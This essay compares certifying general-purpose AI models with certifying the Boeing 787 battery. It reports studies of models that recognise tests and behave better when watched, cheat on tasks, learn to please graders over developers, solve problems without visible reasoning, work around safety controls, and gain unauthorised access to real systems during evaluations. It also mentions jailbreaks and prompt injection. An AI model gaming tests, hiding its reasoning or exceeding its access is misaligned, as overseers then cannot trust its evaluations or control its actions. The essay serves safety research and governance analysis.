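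In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a model, even in models with trillions of parameters. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

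testingthewaters also cites Goodfire's finding that researchers could remove the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations and increase a model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. That is impressive if the aim is to explain ordinary behaviour. A safety argument mostly concerns rare behaviour, which hardly affects an average and could depend on the part the researchers removed.

Interpretability can already help answer a specific question about an incident, much as taking apart a failed battery can, with the advantage that the model has not been damaged by fire. But interpretability cannot yet give engineers a reliable list of failure modes to start from. This limitation strengthens the case for safeguards that work without a known cause, and weakens any plan to certify a model by inspecting its parts.

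Such tools are also increasingly needed because an easier way to monitor models is becoming less reliable. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

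### Models that recognise tests

A hot battery behaves the same way in a laboratory as on an aircraft if the conditions match. A general-purpose AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use because it can often distinguish between them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed spontaneous or planned, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Given one random test record and one random real one, the models scored the test higher about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google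 models, the newest from each company did best.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on what they recognise, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test.

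A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

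Other results suggest a weaker effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models with published weights, in which inserting or removing remarks about testing changed the models' answers little or not at all. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This doesn't show that suspicion made the model more cautious, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but it went ahead and poured after guessing that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

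Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences. A tester therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.2% of tests. Running a hundred times as many tests will only make them more certain of a figure that is five times too low. The rule of three has the same weakness, because it gives an upper limit only for the failure rate in tests.

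Developers already have to decide what to do with such results, and in one case Anthropic was more careful than Boeing was with the nail test. In October 2025, Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document that describes the model and its evaluations. The tests used extreme scenarios meant to tempt the model into crimes such as blackmail, and Haiku had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic explained, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that it did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

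Discarding a test still leaves a gap in the evidence, and the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, an examination of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's other results for the effect of awareness.

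The battery's history suggests a partial answer to the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Testers can treat test awareness as an operating condition, like temperature, and include the worst case, which for many harms is a model that detects no sign of testing. They can build tests from records of real use, suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness where they have access to them, and compare the results with what they find by monitoring the model after release. This gives much stronger evidence than thousands of clean results from tests the model can recognise.

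### Models that learn to please the grader

A mild test can give a misleading result for a battery, but it can't teach the battery to pass, whereas AI models learn from being scored during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic one, scores a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader seems to reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

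Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure how much a model seeks reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more each copy followed the grader's supposed preference, the more the model was seeking reward.

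They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. The figures are still strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the problem as a side effect. The late version looked honest in one condition, but its honesty largely disappeared when it had learned that the grader would reward something else.

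This weakens the procedure of finding a fault, correcting it and repeating the test, which works well for batteries. If a developer trains a model on the cases it failed, the model may learn only what the grader rewards there. Højmark and colleagues add that more varied training cases may not help either, because a skilled reward-seeker scores as well as an honest model on all of them. The developer therefore needs evidence from situations where pleasing the grader and following the developer's intentions lead to different actions.

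### Copies that share every flaw

All the 787's batteries had the same design, but each cell had its own small manufacturing defects and history of heat and use, so failures came mostly one at a time. The record after the redesign suggests about one vent per 400,000 hours for each battery. If the two batteries on an aircraft fail independently, the chance that both vent during the same 10-hour flight is (1/40,000)<sup>2</sup>, or about 1 in 1.6 billion.

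The failure probabilities of two copies of a model can't be multiplied this way, because the copies are identical in every internal number. If a request gets a dangerous answer from one copy in 1 of 30 attempts, it will get one from every other copy at the same rate. This problem has long been familiar in aviation from ordinary software. McCormick and colleagues cite cases of redundant computers that failed together because they ran the same faulty program.

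Shared flaws make redundancy less useful and a different kind of barrier, such as a fixed limit on payments, more useful. They also give a developer less reason to wait for a second failure before withdrawing a system. The FAA grounded the 787 after a second battery failed. After the first failure, the fault might still have been limited to one badly made cell. A developer that confirms a serious flaw in one copy of a model already knows that every other copy has it.

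### Deliberate attacks

People deliberately try to make AI models fail, which nobody did with the 787's batteries. These attackers can search for a method, refine it and share it, so the failure rate depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the model.

Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely enter one by accident, but once somebody posts one online, the failure rate on random prompts no longer describes the risk.

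Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical "jailbreak", or way around the safeguards, in Fable. How much that result means depends on how well and how long the testers searched. Resistance also varies with the type of attack. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

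Attackers therefore make the lesson about setting numerical limits on failure less applicable to AI models, and the lesson about provoking failures on purpose more important. They also give developers a reason to look beyond aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses cybersecurity as its precedent for dealing with hostile users. In cybersecurity, developers keep monitoring a product after release, coordinate with the people who discover its weaknesses, and have a duty to fix those weaknesses.

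### Frequent changes

Downer argues that the aviation industry knows its aircraft are reliable largely because their designs stay stable. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in 2003 and received it in 2011. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. When models change every 10 to 12 weeks, there is little time to gain experience with each version.

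New versions do not improve in every respect. Anthropic found less misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, but slightly more than in Opus 5. Findings can also go out of date within days, as when peralice reported that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told of a test, four days after publishing a post about models that lacked this ability.

Updates to an AI model make its service record less useful. They also make it more important to record the assumptions behind its certification, as the battery failures taught, and to set a date or event at which each assumption expires. A developer can limit the problem by keeping an older version available, unchanged, for customers who need a long service record, but it then has to maintain the safeguards for both versions.

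### Many functions and no fixed limit on harm

Because the 787's battery had one job, safety engineers can start by asking what would happen if it did that job badly, at the wrong time or not at all. A general-purpose model has no single job to start from. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both products has helped engineers move software to new systems, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Any list of its functions would be incomplete, and so would any list of hazards derived from it.

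Unlike a battery, whose fuel is all inside one case, an AI model has no natural limit on the harm it can do. That harm depends on the computers, people and money the model can reach, and this access can change without any change to the model.

Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A laboratory that drives a nail into a battery knows roughly how large a fire to prepare for, but an AI developer that provokes dangerous behaviour has no comparable estimate of the possible harm, even though it needs to contain the test as carefully as the product.

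### What is easier with AI

Some differences favour AI, most obviously that models are cheaper to test. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found it working around safety controls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event requires about 30,000 trials. That many trials is affordable with a model, but with 787 batteries, which weigh 28 kilograms each, it would mean destroying 840 tonnes of them.

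Exact copies also allow better experiments. The Japanese investigators had to use two batteries to compare a grounded one with an ungrounded one, and the cells may have differed in ways nobody could see. Højmark and colleagues started from the same model in both conditions, so only the documents or chance could make its behaviour differ, and they ran about 300 trials to reduce the role of chance.

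A developer can keep a complete record of what a hosted model received and produced and run the same model on the same input again, whereas investigators could not restore the Boston battery to its condition at 10:20 that morning. Developers should use this advantage fully, for example by saving the exact version, instructions and settings behind every serious incident.

AI models can also be repaired quickly, with remedies tried at a rate no battery laboratory could match. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes giving Claude the task of training models to reduce 10 kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude worked through the research literature, tried out methods and data, and found fixes for all 10 that improved the benchmark results without reducing the models' capabilities.

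Benchmarks can also mislead. A model that detects tests or tailors its answers to its grader can score higher without improving in use, and faster repairs then produce misleading scores sooner. AI's advantages over batteries are greatest for ordinary faults, such as mistakes in code, which look the same in a test as in use.

### Why embedded components are closer to the battery

Most of these differences shrink or disappear for an embedded machine-learning component. A runway detector can serve as the example again:

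| | 787 battery | Runway detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Stores and supplies electricity | Locates a runway in an image | Open-ended |
| Effect of testing | Depends only on the physical conditions | Simulated images may differ from real ones | The model may recognise the test |
| Differences between copies | Manufacturing, age and use | None in the model itself | None between copies of one version |
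| Deliberate attack | Not part of this failure | Possible through what the camera sees | Routine |
| Changes after approval | Need approval | Developers can freeze the model | Often every few months |
| Limit on harm | Material and energy in the case | Largest error that passes an independent check | Depends on access and use |

A narrow detector may perform worse on real images than on simulated ones, but it can't recognize a test or change its behavior to please anyone. Engineers can therefore treat the difference as a problem of realism, like the missing ground wire. McCormick and colleagues also object that a system that learns violates safety analysis's basic assumption that the system will behave predictably. That objection is much weaker when developers stop the training before approval, although the detector can still behave unexpectedly on inputs they did not foresee. McCormick and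 colleagues list considerations for machine learning systems that range from the choice of learning algorithm to squashed insects on a camera lens.

Shared flaws are the exception, because here the detector is more like other software than like a battery. If an aircraft carries two identical detectors, glare that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so the backup should work differently, for example by using radio signals.

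A general-purpose model does not become an embedded component when someone installs it in a machine. The robot controllers in *SayDo* had a physical job, but they were general-purpose models, and some of them wrote about the test they suspected they were in. A certifier who receives such a product should apply the stricter column of the table, whatever the product's label.

### Should AI governance copy aviation?

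These differences underlie a wider dispute about whether aviation is a good model for governing AI. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should borrow aviation's documentation, outside validation and clear human accountability. They argue that aviation's software rules helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their legal liability.

Kierans and colleagues describe a range of opinion on how closely AI should follow high-risk industries in general. Some writers believe that company-wide controls from those industries need only minor adjustment for advanced AI. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tested two established methods of hazard analysis. One examines how each part of a system could fail, and the other examines how the system's controls could lead to an unsafe state. They found hazards with both methods in how teams build and use machine-learning systems, but the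 methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Other writers would choose a different tool for each kind of harm, taking some from finance, nuclear energy or the containment of dangerous organisms. Kierans and colleagues place their own case studies in this last group.

Rismani and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because it rests on a trial. It shows that the methods find some real hazards in AI systems, but not that they find enough for a regulator to rely on the methods.

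McCormick and colleagues, who have inside knowledge of aviation, are more doubtful. They note that DO-178C was written for software that reads sensors, processes the data and sends commands to actuators and displays. They find it unclear how the standard's objectives could apply to machine learning, or how well they would work if they did. They also describe established safety strategies as little more than "cumulative scar tissue" from earlier accidents. If so, an AI developer can copy the procedures in a few months but has no comparable history of accidents to base them on, and people may trust the resulting paperwork more than they should.

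The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different parts of aviation in mind. McCormick and colleagues also want newcomers to report incidents openly, monitor their products closely and introduce novelty in small steps. Those practices don't depend on stable designs or on parts that fail independently, but a limit of one failure in a billion hours does. That limit is therefore a poor standard for a general-purpose model and a more reasonable one for a runway detector.

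Aviation and AI differ more in pace. The claim that aviation's rules have helped innovation comes from an industry that takes years to approve a new aircraft and adopts new materials only after long experience elsewhere. A company that releases a model every 10 to 12 weeks could not keep that schedule if meeting the rules took even a year. McCormick and colleagues, who advise "slow, careful, incremental exploration" of AI, would count that in the rules' favour. A developer with competitors abroad will see it as the main drawback. The 787's history cannot show how much delay is worth accepting.
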